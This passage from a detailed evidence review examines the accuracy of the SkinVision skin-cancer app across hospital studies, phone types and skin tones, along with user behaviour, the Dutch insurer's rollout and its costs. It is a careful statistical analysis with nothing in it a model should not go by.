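SkinVision paid for the study through an unrestricted grant. According to the funding statement, the company took no part in the design, data collection, analysis or writing, or in the decision to submit the paper. Three of the eight authors (Siegel, Nijsten and Wakkee) had co-written the paper with the 95% figure. These ties would have given the team a reason to hope for a result near 95%, which makes the lower result easier to believe.

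### iPhone against Android

The app's sensitivity was 91.0% on the iPhone and 83.0% on the Android phone, so it missed nearly twice as large a share of cancers and precursors on Android. If the app were equally sensitive on both phones, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 50 (p = 0.02).

The evidence may be a little weaker than that. If the team tested each lesion on only one phone, the percentages correspond to about 122 of 134 cancers and precursors flagged on the iPhone and 117 of 141 on Android. A standard two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.05. The two phones would also have been tested on different lesions, and one set may have been easier to classify.

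Even so, an advertised sensitivity should specify the phone used to measure it. The hospital photographs behind the 95% claim were all taken with iPhones, and the Basel team used only an iPhone SE. There is less evidence for Android phones, and the results look worse.

A more expensive camera does not guarantee a better result either. Phillips and colleagues compared an iPhone 6s, a Samsung Galaxy S6 and a digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) camera. For biopsied lesions, the chance that the algorithm would score a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion was 90.1% with the iPhone, 85.8% with the Galaxy and 86.9% with the DSLR. The confidence intervals overlap, so these differences could be due to chance. But at 95% sensitivity, the DSLR had by far the lowest specificity, at 27.6% for biopsied lesions.

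The app's results also varied with where a lesion was on the body. In skin folds, the Rotterdam team measured a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 56.6%, compared with 84.2% and 72.0% on smooth skin. The app flagged a larger share of both harmful and harmless lesions in the folds, so its higher sensitivity there does not mean it was better at telling them apart.

### Basel: 224 warnings against nine

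Between January and June 2021, the Basel team studied 114 patients at high risk of melanoma. Fifty-nine were melanoma patients. The other 55 had at least 100 moles, several atypical moles, a strong family history or a known genetic risk. The team excluded people with the two darkest skin types. *Melanoma Detection in Switzerland With VECTRA*, the study's public registration, shows that University Hospital Basel mainly wanted to evaluate Vectra, a machine that photographs the whole body in three dimensions, and included the phone app SkinVision for comparison.

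Each patient went through these steps:

1. A dermatologist examined the magnified skin through a dermatoscope and classed each pigmented lesion as benign or suspicious.
2. Trained staff photographed every pigmented lesion of at least 3 mm, and any smaller suspicious one, with SkinVision version 6.8.1. They recorded only the high-risk ratings.
3. Vectra and a two-dimensional system called FotoFinder photographed the whole body. Their software then scored dermoscopic close-ups of the same lesions.
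4. The dermatologist looked again, knowing the scores from Vectra and FotoFinder but not SkinVision's rating.
5. Surgeons removed lesions that worried the dermatologist or scored above a set cut-off on either machine, usually no more than two per visit.

SkinVision flagged 224 of the 1,204 lesions, FotoFinder 47, Vectra 39 and the dermatologists 9. After seeing the machines' scores, the dermatologists flagged 12. Jahn and colleagues report that SkinVision flagged lesions 27 times as often as the dermatologists did. They seem to have divided rounded percentages, 19% by 0.7%, since the counts give a ratio of 25.

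Jahn and colleagues multiplied that ratio, 27, by 9.6, a published average for the number of lesions doctors treat per melanoma diagnosed, and warned that the app might push the number to 259. But in their own data, the app's 224 warnings included five known melanomas, or about 45 warnings per melanoma. A person who gets a warning is also supposed to see a doctor, not go straight to an operation, and the Basel dermatologists would have left nearly all of these lesions alone.

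The number of warnings was also close to what would be expected from SkinVision's own claim. Udrea and colleagues had reported a specificity of 78.3%, which implies about 260 false alarms among the 1,198 Basel lesions not known to be melanomas. The app raised 219. A specificity of 78% can still mean many false alarms when each patient has several lesions checked. Patients in Basel had about ten checked each and received an average of two warnings.

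Jahn and colleagues also report that patients and dermatologists had little confidence in the app. When asked whether its assessment was trustworthy, 49 of the 114 patients said yes, 13 said no and 45 did not know. None of the patients had seen the app's ratings, which the researchers withheld because of the many false positives. Their answers therefore reflect general attitudes to a phone app rather than experience of its advice.

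### Where the 41.3% and the 83.3% come from

The Basel abstract gives SkinVision's sensitivity as "41.3–83.3%". The two ends of this range measure different things, although it looks like a margin of uncertainty around one quantity.

The upper figure is based on histology. Surgeons removed 61 lesions, of which six were melanomas, and the app had flagged five. The 95% confidence interval for that result is 36% to 99.6%. An app that catches 95% of melanomas would miss at least one of six about a quarter of the time, and an app that catches only half would find at least five about one time in nine. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to exclude studies with fewer than about 20 melanomas from their pooled results, a minimum well above the six here.

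The dermatologists also caught five of the six, but raised four false alarms among the other 55 removed lesions, compared with the app's 22, for specificities of 92.7% and 60.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the dermatologists, who had a dermatoscope and the patient in front of them, while the app had one ordinary photograph.

The lower figure, 41.3%, is based on a composite standard. Jahn and colleagues counted a lesion as benign only if the dermatologist, FotoFinder and Vectra all classified it as benign, which they did for 1,129 lesions. At least one of the three classified the other 75 as suspicious. SkinVision flagged 31 of those 75, or 41.3%.

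Most of the 75 were not melanomas. The dermatologists flagged at most 12, so at least 63 counted as suspicious only because one of the other AI systems had scored them above its cut-off. Applying the same standard to everyone else shows that it has little to do with finding cancer.

| Source of the rating | Flagged among the 75 | "Sensitivity" against the composite |
|---|---|---|
| FotoFinder | 47 | 63% |
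| Vectra | 39 | 52% |
| SkinVision | 31 | 41% |
| Dermatologists, before seeing any scores | 9 | 12% |
| An imaginary app that flags only the six known melanomas | 6 | 8% |

By this measure the dermatologists did much worse than SkinVision, and an app that picked out exactly the known melanomas would have come last.

SkinVision did not flag 44 of the 75 lesions, and all 44 count as misses under the composite standard. Surgeons removed 34 of them, and histology showed that one was a melanoma, 0.9 mm thick, and 33 were not melanomas. The remaining ten had no histology. So if the task was to find melanoma, at least three quarters of the supposed misses were correct ratings. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a later review that accepted only histology as proof of a melanoma, sensibly used the figure of five out of six melanomas flagged.

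The composite standard can also count the app's correct warnings as errors. SkinVision alone flagged 193 lesions, and its warnings did not lead to excision, so the researchers presumed all 193 harmless. If one was an early melanoma, the study counted a correct warning as a false alarm. All four judges may also have missed a melanoma among the 936 lesions that none of them flagged.

Jahn and colleagues compare the app's "area under the curve" of 62% to 72% with the 90.1% that Phillips and colleagues reported. This measure normally summarises accuracy across many cut-offs. The Basel team had only one cut-off, high risk or not, which makes the area the average of sensitivity and specificity. The comparison therefore exaggerates the app's disadvantage.

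### Why the verdicts differ

| | Rotterdam | Basel |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 372 adults with a suspicious lesion | 114 adults at high risk of melanoma |
| Lesions tested | Suspicious lesions and harmless controls | Nearly every pigmented lesion of 3 mm or more |
| What counted as disease | Any skin cancer or precursor | Melanoma |
| Share with the disease | 35% | 0.5% |
| Reference standard | Histology, otherwise a dermatologist's diagnosis | Histology for 61 lesions, otherwise agreement between a dermatologist and two AI systems |
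| High-risk ratings that were correct | 239 of 390 (61%) | 5 of 224 (2%) |

Prevalence explains most of the disagreement. In Rotterdam, three in five warnings were for a cancer or precursor, which made the app look promising. In Basel, only one in 45 was for a known melanoma. At the sensitivity (86.9%) and specificity (80.1%) measured in Rotterdam, an app used where 0.5% of lesions are melanomas would have a positive predictive value of 2.1%, close to the 2.2% found in Basel.

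Specificity was also similar when the benign lesions were of a similar kind. It was 80.1% for the Rotterdam controls and 82.9% for the 1,129 Basel lesions that nobody else suspected. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, the Dutch home-use pilot, reported 80.0% for 35 benign lesions. For benign lesions that surgeons had removed, specificity in Basel was 60.0%, well above the 32.9% in Rotterdam for lesions with histology. But the Basel surgeons removed many lesions because of a machine's score rather than a doctor's suspicion, so the two groups are not equivalent.

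Whether a warning about a lesion counts as correct depends on the target disease. SkinVision looks for all common skin cancers. The 16 "other" lesions that the Basel pathologists examined included pigmented basal cell carcinoma. A warning about this cancer counted as a false alarm in Basel but would have counted as a success in Rotterdam.

The threshold and the software may also have differed. Jahn and colleagues describe low, medium and high ratings and counted only the high ones as warnings, whereas Smak Gregoor and colleagues describe a version with only low and high ratings. If some Basel lesions were rated medium, counting them as warnings could only have raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. The tests also took place up to a year and a half apart, and SkinVision regularly retrained its classifier.

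### What the tests mean for the 95% claim

The Rotterdam study is the stronger evidence against the claim. Its confidence interval for sensitivity, 82.3% to 90.7%, lies entirely below the claimed 95%, and it is based on almost as many cancers and precursors as the original figure (275 against 285). The phone used may account for part of the drop. On the iPhone alone, the app detected an implied 122 of 134, which gives an interval of roughly 85% to 95%, just reaching the claimed figure. The study also tested a 2020 neural network, so its results cannot prove that Udrea's 2018 algorithm did worse than reported, though a customer in 2020 would have been using the newer one.

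Smak Gregoor and colleagues later combined the two results into a range, writing that validation of the app's neural network had shown a sensitivity of 87–95% and a specificity of 70–78%. But the higher figures came from Udrea's study, in which a support vector machine rather than a neural network made the final rating. SkinVision attributes the 95% and 78% to "the SkinVision Service", although Udrea and colleagues tested the algorithm without the dermatologists who check its ratings.

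Both hospital tests support the advertised specificity of 78% for ordinary harmless lesions but contradict it for harmless lesions that look suspicious, which Udrea and colleagues had largely left out.

The Basel test provides almost no evidence about the claimed 95% sensitivity. The app caught five of six melanomas, which is compatible with the claim but also with an app that misses half of all melanomas. The 41.3% figure measures agreement rather than sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity near 95% to within five percentage points would take about 73 melanomas, or about 1,400 patients at the rate found in Basel. The hospital's registration lists 455 patients in the wider project. Even if the app had rated all their lesions, there would be only about 24 melanomas at that rate, and catching 20 of them would give a confidence interval from 63% to 95%.

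## Untrained users and darker skin: groups missing from most tests

Trained staff took the photographs in Basel, and the Rotterdam team used the app in hospital clinics. At home, an untrained user has to choose a spot, take a usable picture and decide what to do about the rating. App users also tend to be younger than the hospital patients, and some have skin types that several studies excluded.

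### Getting a usable photograph

SkinVision's first versions accepted any picture, and many were too poor to analyse or showed no lesion, according to de Carvalho. In 2014 the company added a camera module, software that takes a picture only when the image is in focus and the whole lesion is in the frame, with no hair or shadow across it. A 2018 update also blocked pictures in uneven light. The module won't photograph some lesions, such as those under a nail or near clothing in a skin fold.

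De Carvalho reports that the module cut blurry photographs by about 52% compared with an ordinary phone camera. Together with changes to the algorithm, it lowered the share of assessments that produced no rating from an average of 26% in 2016 to 2% in 2018. These are the company's own data, and other counts differ. Counts from Udrea and colleagues imply a share of 0.8% for October 2016 to October 2018 and 1.8% for the summer of 2018 alone. Among the Dutch insurer's customers in 2019, the share was 4.8%.

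These percentages may leave out people who gave up. If the module keeps rejecting someone's photographs and they stop trying, the algorithm never receives an image, so there may be no failed assessment to count. Smak Gregoor and colleagues report that 47,879 of the insurer's customers installed the app, but only 20,777 (43%) got at least one rating. The other 57% is not a failure rate, because many of those customers may never have tried to photograph anything. Still, the failure rate could be a few per cent per photograph but much higher per person.

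The pilot study *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, known as AIM HIGH, reports how many patients could use SkinVision without help. In 2021 and 2022, Dutch researchers offered the app to patients who had contacted one of three general practices about a suspicious lesion. Of the 50 who took part, 22 (44%) managed the app alone, 24 (48%) needed help from a researcher, friend or relative, and four (8%) got no rating even with a researcher's help. SkinVision funded the pilot but had no role in its design or analysis.

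The 44% averages two very different groups. Thirty-one patients used the app at home, and two of them needed a researcher's help. The other 19 used it at the practice, many because they had trouble with technology, and 18 of them needed help. At most one patient at the practice could have succeeded alone, so at least 21 of the 22 successes were at home, or about two thirds of the home group.

People who choose to download an app probably resemble the home group, so 44% may be too pessimistic for SkinVision's customers. Some patients at the practice also struggled with an unfamiliar device, and some gave up quickly, perhaps because a researcher was watching. But the figure is a useful warning for a health service that wants every patient with a worrying mole to use an app first.

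Of the 24 people who needed help, 19 had a lesion in an awkward place. Software that rejects blurred pictures doesn't help someone who can't reach the spot. Two of the four failures involved hair-covered lesions around the ear. The other two lesions had no pigment, and the algorithm could not distinguish them from the surrounding skin. AIM HIGH's accuracy figures (nine of ten cancers and precursors flagged, 28 of 35 harmless lesions cleared) exclude these four lesions.

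Users also have to pick the right spot. In *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*, dermatologists and general practitioners doubted that people without training can tell which lesions are suspicious. One dermatologist's biggest worry was that nobody examines the rest of the skin. AIM HIGH could not test whether users pick the right lesion, because each patient had already chosen one to show a doctor.

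The type of phone may also matter. Udrea and colleagues trained their algorithm on users' photographs, 87% of which came from iPhones. That might help explain why the app missed more cancers on Android in the Rotterdam study, although that study tested a later neural network whose training images may have come from a different mix of phones.

### Younger users, older patients

By September 2018, 635,807 people had used SkinVision to check at least one lesion. De Carvalho reports that of the 355,491 who gave their age, 31% were under 30 and only 7% were 60 or older. The other 44% of users gave no age, so the true shares could be different.

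Skin cancer is mostly a disease of older people. The patients in Rotterdam had a median age of 71, and Jahn and colleagues report a mean age of 60 for the melanoma patients in Basel. The Dutch insurer's app users were 48 on average. Smak Gregoor and colleagues acknowledge that many older people at risk of skin cancer were not using the app, which limited how many cancers it could find.

Cancer is rarer among younger users, so a larger share of their high-risk ratings will be false alarms. They also have fewer carcinomas and actinic keratoses, which are common in hospital studies of older patients, so the sensitivity measured in those studies may not apply to younger users.

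Distrust may not be the main reason so few older people use the app. In Basel, patients over 60 were about three times as likely as younger ones to call it trustworthy, although Jahn and colleagues note that other surveys found the opposite or no difference. Even people who trust the app may find it hard to photograph places such as their own shoulder blades.

### What people say they would do with a result

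In AIM HIGH, 28 patients had a harmless lesion that the app rated low risk. Fifteen of them (54%) said the rating would have reassured them enough to cancel their appointment. Because the group was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 72%. The question was also hypothetical, since they all went on to see the doctor. Only one patient, who was not among the study's 50 participants, is known to have skipped a visit because of a low-risk rating. This person had used the app independently, no longer saw a reason to see the doctor, and declined to join the study.

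The app could greatly reduce consultations for harmless skin lesions. The researchers estimate that a Dutch general practitioner sees about 177 such lesions a year. If 15 of every 35 patients with them stayed at home, as the answers in AIM HIGH imply, the doctor would have about 76 fewer consultations. But someone with cancer might stay at home too. The app wrongly cleared one lesion in the pilot, an actinic keratosis, and that patient would still have gone to the doctor. One case is too few to show that patients can safely stay at home on the app's advice.

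The doctors in AIM HIGH also responded to the app. They made a diagnosis before learning its rating and could then revise their plan. None changed the diagnosis, but five changed the treatment. One change led to a referral for a lesion that turned out to be premalignant, and another to the needless excision of a harmless wart-like growth. In two more cases the doctor chose or considered more aggressive care for an actinic keratosis, and in the fifth the doctor replaced a referral with a check-up after a low-risk rating.

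Insurance claims, which record what patients did, suggest the opposite of the 54% figure. Among the Dutch insurer's customers who received only low-risk ratings, 3.5% had a claim for a harmless mole or growth within a year, compared with 1.7% of similar people who did not use the app. Part of that gap is probably because worried people are more likely both to download an app and to see a doctor.

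Everyone in AIM HIGH had already contacted a doctor, so the app could remove a visit but not add one. Many of the insurer's customers may not have been planning to see a doctor, and for them the app could only add visits. A company that quotes the 54% as a likely saving would have to show that its customers resemble the people in AIM HIGH.

#### Does a dermatologist's name on the result help?

*Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine using an app out of either worry or curiosity about a mole. Each then saw four invented results, two high-risk and two low-risk. At each risk level, one result was attributed to AI alone and the other to AI plus a dermatologist who had reviewed the photograph remotely.

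Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.7 for AI alone and 76.9 for AI supervised by a dermatologist. Supervision also multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice by 1.7, which does not mean that 1.7 times as many people would follow it. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many said they would make an appointment within a week.

| Result shown | AI alone | AI and dermatologist |
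|---|---|---|
| High risk | 794 of 879 (90%) | 828 of 879 (94%) |
| Low risk | 298 of 879 (34%) | 249 of 879 (28%) |

About a third of participants would have booked promptly despite a low-risk result from AI, and a dermatologist's review persuaded only about one in 18 of all participants to wait. This is a small benefit if a dermatologist has to look at every photograph. Swain and colleagues suggest reserving the review for users with high-risk ratings, or for those who are worried despite a low-risk rating.

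Making a prompt appointment after a low-risk result has been classed as "neglect" of the app's advice, but it may be sensible for the patient, since the app can miss a melanoma.

Delay after a high-risk rating is the more dangerous kind of neglect. When the rating came from AI alone, 12% of the curious participants and 7% of the worried ones would not have booked an appointment within a week. A dermatologist's review lowered these shares to 7% and 5%. People who photograph a mole out of curiosity may be more likely to dismiss a warning as a false alarm.

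These answers were still about an imaginary mole. Each participant could compare both kinds of result, which may have exaggerated the difference. The panel was also unusually engaged with healthcare, and its average age of 62.5 was well above that of app users. The insurer's data are also a reason for caution, because dermatologists had reviewed those customers' photographs as well, and people with only low-risk ratings still made more claims for harmless lesions.

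#### Knowing the condition without knowing what to do

A better algorithm would not necessarily lead to better decisions. Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe a Google survey in which 2,345 people imagined that a photographed skin problem and its medical history were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to look up the problem with their usual tools, with a prototype AI that suggested matching conditions, or with the same display showing a dermatologist panel's answers instead of the AI's, which amounted to a perfect algorithm.

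| | Usual tools | AI | Dermatologists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the condition correctly | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Chose an appropriate next step | 60% | No significant improvement | 63.5% |

Even when shown the dermatologists' answers, participants chose the right next step only slightly more often. People with the AI were a little more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% against 27%). The result may be less discouraging for melanoma apps, because they usually tell users whether to see a doctor and the prototype did not. But it shows that a correct label may help little if users have to work out the advice for themselves.

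#### Choosing an app in the first place

Jagemann, Hegner and Hirschfeld (2026), in *The Role of Rating Valence in AI Skin Cancer App Acceptance*, compared what people said with what they did. They tracked the eye movements of 76 adults aged 18 to 33 viewing a mock app-store page for an invented skin cancer app. They also tested the effect of a single review score by changing one of the three visible user ratings from five stars to one for 34 participants.

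The bad rating had no detectable effect on trust, intention to use the app or where people looked. Adjusted for the size of each part of the page, participants spent the most time on the description, followed by the reviews. They spent about an eighth as much time on the price or the data protection notice, even though they had rated price as very important. Of six comparisons between stated importance and viewing time, only the one for reviews showed a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.28).

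The experiment tested how people choose an app, not how they respond to a rating, and none of the participants had ever used a skin cancer app. But if buyers do concentrate on the description, an inflated accuracy figure there could influence their choice more than a one-star review.

### The skin types that studies left out

Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dates from 1975 and runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). It began as a guide to how easily skin burns and tans, and many now think it distinguishes too few shades of dark skin. In 2021, Google told Reuters that it was working on an alternative (Tech Newsday, *Google Looks For Alternative Method Of Classifying Skin Tones*).

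Jahn and colleagues excluded the darkest skin types, V and VI, from the Basel study, and Udrea and colleagues excluded them from the user photographs behind SkinVision's 95% claim. Those photographs included the training images, so the algorithm was trained on no users' pictures of the darkest skin. Udrea's team also excluded lesions under the nails, one of the places where melanoma tends to appear in people with dark skin.

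AIM HIGH did not exclude anyone by skin type, but 45 of its 50 patients described themselves as white, four as light brown and one as dark. The researchers report similar accuracy across skin types, but five people are far too few to establish that.

Skin cancer is less common in people with darker skin, so a study would need many more darker-skinned participants to include enough cancers. This practical difficulty helps explain the gap, but it doesn't justify assuming that the results carry over. Shah and Agarwal point out that skin cancer is often more harmful and more deadly in people with darker skin. They also cite a count in which skin types V and VI made up only 10.5% of the skin images in medical textbooks.

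#### Four apps on Stanford's images

For their January 2026 test, Shah and Agarwal used Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 clinic photographs of 570 patients. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis. Shah and Agarwal selected 102 images, 34 from each of three skin-tone groups, and uploaded them to three consumer apps and to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, by then an older model. The table shows how often each named the exact condition.

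| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 of 34 | 9 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Rash Detector | 5 of 34 | 7 of 34 | 5 of 34 |
| Rash ID | 9 of 34 | 8 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Skin Scanner | 10 of 34 | 6 of 34 | 8 of 34 |
| All four | 25.0% | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| Sensitivity for cancer, all four | 42.7% | 55.9% | 41.2% |
| Specificity, all four | 79.4% | 67.7% | 69.1% |

Accuracy fell as skin got darker, but the difference between the lightest and darkest groups was only nine correct answers out of 136. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Sensitivity was almost the same for the lightest and darkest skin, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.167). Sensitivity and specificity added up to 122% for the lightest group and 110% for the darkest, compared with 100% for random flagging. This is weak evidence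 of a disadvantage for dark skin, but there is stronger evidence that all four products did badly on every skin tone.

The apps gave matching answers more often on darker skin than on the lightest, but those answers could be wrong. One photograph showed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, on type V or VI skin. Three of the four apps identified it as post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation, a harmless darkening after irritation, and the fourth identified it as a bruise.

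The test used stored clinic photographs, so it did not assess how well people could take pictures for the apps. This may be harder on dark skin, where a dark mole may not stand out enough for an app to accept it. Shah and Agarwal also had to drop a fifth app, AI Dermatologist, because it returned errors for most of the images. The test did not include SkinVision.

An earlier test that Shah and Agarwal cite gives better evidence of a gap. Daneshjou and colleagues ran three algorithms on the Stanford images. The chance that an algorithm scored a malignant lesion above a benign one was 64%, 61% and 72% for skin types I and II, but 55%, 50% and 57% for types V and VI. All three did worse on the darkest skin, where the one at 50% did no better than chance.

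Physics World's *AI dermatology tool needs more diverse skin types in its training datasets* (2019) describes the same weakness in Skin Image Search, a consumer app that did not work well on black skin when tested on patients in Uganda. The app is no longer available.

The choice of images can also make an app look good on every skin tone. Shah and Agarwal describe a study in which ChatGPT diagnosed 81% of images correctly, although accuracy was lower on darker skin. The study included ten images of melanoma and none of ordinary moles, so ChatGPT never had to tell one from the other, which is what most users of a melanoma app care about.

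### DermAssist and the data behind it

Google previewed DermAssist, a tool for identifying skin, hair and nail conditions, in May 2021. According to Verdict, the user takes three photographs from different angles and answers questions about skin type, symptoms and how long the problem has lasted. The tool then lists possible matches from 288 conditions. Google said the correct condition appeared among its top three suggestions 84% of the time. This figure covers many conditions and does not show how often the tool would detect a melanoma.

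Critics soon questioned which skin tones the figures covered. Euronews reported that Google had developed the tool with about 65,000 images from 16,114 cases. IAPP's *Dermatology app underrepresents darker skin tones* reported that only 3.5% of the conditions in one Google study came from patients with brown, dark brown or black skin. If that share applied to all 16,114 cases, about 560 would come from these patients, an average of two for each of the 288 conditions. Mutale Nkonde, founder of the group AI for the People, said the imbalance suggested a product optimised for white consumers.

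Vice's *Google's new dermatology app wasn't designed for people with darker skin* reported that type V skin was underrepresented in a second Google study and type VI was absent. Google's slides showed the highest accuracy for Black patients, according to a passage from Vice that UMBC, a university in Maryland, reposted. But Google had grouped those patients by ethnicity, not skin type, and many people who identify as Black have skin lighter than type VI. However the results were grouped, they could not show the tool's accuracy on type VI skin, because the data included none.

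Google replied that the whole field lacks images of patients who are not white, that its researchers had kept this in mind throughout, and that it would refine the tool before releasing it to the public. The shortage of images is a fair explanation for the missing evidence, for SkinVision and other app makers as much as for Google. But users with dark skin still had no accuracy figure that applied to them.

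DermAssist does not seem to have reached a general release. In 2023 Google's page for the tool still described it as undergoing "further market testing", according to Analytics Drift. By then Google had added a simpler skin search to Google Lens, its image search tool, in the United States. Sayres and Liu's June 2026 account of Google's dermatology research describes prototypes built for studies and does not mention DermAssist.

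Google and Stanford researchers tested one of those prototypes in four languages on a more varied group of 110 people with skin problems, many of whom relied on California's public insurance for people with low incomes. Clinicians saw each person right afterwards and judged the prototype's suggestions consistent with their own assessment 86% of the time. Participants relied heavily on comparing their skin with textbook pictures, so a shortage of pictures of dark skin could mislead users even when the algorithm's list contains the right answer.

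## The Dutch insurance rollout and the randomised trial that followed

In 2019 the Dutch health insurer CZ invited all 2,213,212 of its adult customers to use SkinVision for free.

CZ was the first large Dutch insurer to pay for an AI-based skin app, according to *AI en apps voor het herkennen van huidkanker in de praktijk* (Smak Gregoor, 2025), a set of slides for general practitioners. It wanted to stay ahead of its competitors and get customers used to technology in healthcare, according to *Screeningsapp voor de herkenning van huidkanker* (Oosterhoff, Kilic and Coenjaerts, 2025), a policy note from the Dutch public health institute, RIVM.

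The offer made the app available to its intended users, and researchers could use the insurer's billing records to follow what happened to them.

### Who took up the offer

Few customers were interested. The slides give the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 2,213,212 | 100% |
| Installed the app | 47,879 | 2.2% |
| Used it | 23,190 | 1.0% |
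| Got at least one rating | 20,777 | 0.9% |
| Still insured with CZ and analysed | 18,960 | 0.9% |

Most people who installed the app but got no rating never used it. But of the 23,190 who did use it, 2,413 (about one in ten) got no rating. That is roughly twice the failure rate per photograph (4.8%), so the per-photograph rate understates how often users got no rating.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues matched each of the 18,960 users to three customers who had not used the app, 56,880 in all. They matched on age, sex, socioeconomic status, area of residence, number of other illnesses and any skin cancer or precursor in the previous four years. They could not match area of residence for 12% of the controls. They compared the two groups' dermatology claims for 2019.

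| Type of claim | App users | Matched non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Premalignant lesion | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Harmless mole | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Other benign skin tumour | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Unrelated skin condition | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Overall, 6.0% of users had a claim for a (pre)malignant lesion, compared with 4.6% of non-users. For benign lesions, the figures were 5.9% and 1.7%. The difference between users and non-users was therefore three times as large for benign lesions as for (pre)malignant ones.

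A claim records a bill rather than a diagnosis, so it can cover a check-up for a cancer found earlier, and the researchers did not know the type or stage of the cancers. The records also omit ordinary visits to general practitioners, which the insurer did not register separately, so the study probably undercounts their extra work. The study did count their procedures, and they billed for 75 biopsies or excisions per 1,000 app users, compared with 34 per 1,000 non-users. Hospital dermatologists removed about 20 benign lesions per 1,000 users and five per 1,000 non-users.

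### Why reassured users still had more benign claims

App users who never got a high-risk rating had twice as many claims for benign skin lesions as non-users, so false alarms alone do not explain the additional claims among app users.

| Type of claim | Only low-risk ratings (11,919 users) | Their matched controls | At least one high-risk rating (7,041 users) | Their matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
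| Skin cancer | 2.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Benign lesion | 3.5% | 1.7% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Unrelated skin condition | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The most likely reason is that worried people tend both to use the app and to see a dermatologist. Matching on age and medical history cannot correct for worry, because insurers don't record it. The reassured users had no more claims than their controls for unrelated skin conditions, so their concern seems to have been specific to moles and similar spots.

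Other factors may have contributed. Checking one mole may lead a person to notice others. About 13% of all assessments were rated "low risk with symptoms", and someone whose mole has symptoms has a reason to see a doctor whatever the rating. The study also counted claims from the whole of 2019 and does not appear to have excluded those from before a person's first photograph, so some users may have seen a dermatologist before trying the app.

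The reassured group provides a rough estimate of the effect of self-selection. Their rate of benign claims was 1.8 percentage points above that of their controls. If self-selection raised the rate among all users by the same amount, it would account for a little over two fifths of the additional benign claims. The true share could be lower, because the app may have prompted some of the reassured users' visits, or higher, if the people who got high-risk ratings were more worried to begin with.

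The same doubt applies to the additional cancers. People with a high-risk rating had more than twice as many skin cancer claims as people with only low-risk ratings. Their matched controls, whom the app never rated, also had more skin cancer claims than the low-risk group's controls (4.1% against 2.6%), so part of the gap reflects age, medical history and the other matched characteristics rather than the accuracy of the ratings.

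Of the 773 users with a skin cancer claim, 331 had received only low-risk ratings. A claim could concern an earlier cancer or a spot the person never photographed, so the app did not necessarily miss 331 cancers. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from the billing data because they do not link claims to photographs.

### The dermatologists behind the algorithm

The dermatologists who checked CZ customers' photographs downgraded 5,098 of the 15,083 high-risk ratings (34%) to low risk and upgraded 1,277 of the 45,990 low-risk ratings (3%). After their review, the share of assessments rated high risk fell from 23.5% to 17.6%.

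Oosterhoff and colleagues describe the downgraded ratings as false positives and the upgraded ones as false negatives. These labels are too strong, because a dermatologist judging a photograph can also be wrong.

The dermatologists' review limits what another insurer can learn from the study. Without it, about a third more warnings would have stood, and users would not have received the 1,277 alarms that came only from a dermatologist. Even with the review, users saw the algorithm's false alarms before a dermatologist could correct them. Smak Gregoor and colleagues put a user in the high-risk group if either the algorithm or a dermatologist had rated a picture high risk, so the group includes people whom a dermatologist had since told not to worry.

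### The cost of an additional (pre)malignant lesion

Dermatology care cost an average of €64.97 per app user and €43.09 per non-user over the year. Smak Gregoor and colleagues calculated the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the difference in cost divided by the difference in results:

cost per additional lesion = (cost with the app − cost without it) ÷ (share with a (pre)malignant claim with the app − share without it)

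The cost was €2,567 per additional (pre)malignant lesion, including its treatment. The paper attributes €1,843 of this to claims for benign lesions, but its formula for that figure also includes the price of the app. The published averages imply that additional care cost about €10 per user for benign lesions and another €10 for (pre)malignant ones, which leaves about €16 for the app itself. On that breakdown, care for benign lesions accounts for about €730 of the €2,567, and the app for about €1,100.

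A better algorithm may not solve the cost problem. In the simulation, an app with perfect sensitivity and specificity would still have cost €1,119 per additional lesion, while some less accurate apps would have cost up to €10,839.

For comparison, the researchers cite an American estimate of about €2,323 per additional lesion found through full-body examinations by dermatologists. The app looks like reasonable value beside that figure, but the calculation for the app assumes that it caused the whole difference in (pre)malignant claims. If worried people would have had more of these claims anyway, each additional lesion found because of the app cost more. The calculation also counts an actinic keratosis the same as a melanoma, and a third of the users' (pre)malignant claims were for premalignant lesions.

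### A trial to remove self-selection

The same Rotterdam group then ran a randomised trial, SPOT, with another insurer, the non-profit DSW. DSW invited about 226,000 adult customers in and around Rotterdam, and 19,009 (8%) joined between August and December 2021. The researchers randomly assigned them in a 3:2 ratio, giving 11,473 people free access to SkinVision for a year and leaving 7,536 with their usual care. Because assignment was random, worried people should have been equally common in both groups.

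The researchers expected the app group to have more claims for skin cancer and its precursors but fewer for benign lesions, according to the trial's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, the Dutch register of medical research. Claims for benign lesions would fall if a low-risk rating saved people a visit to the doctor.

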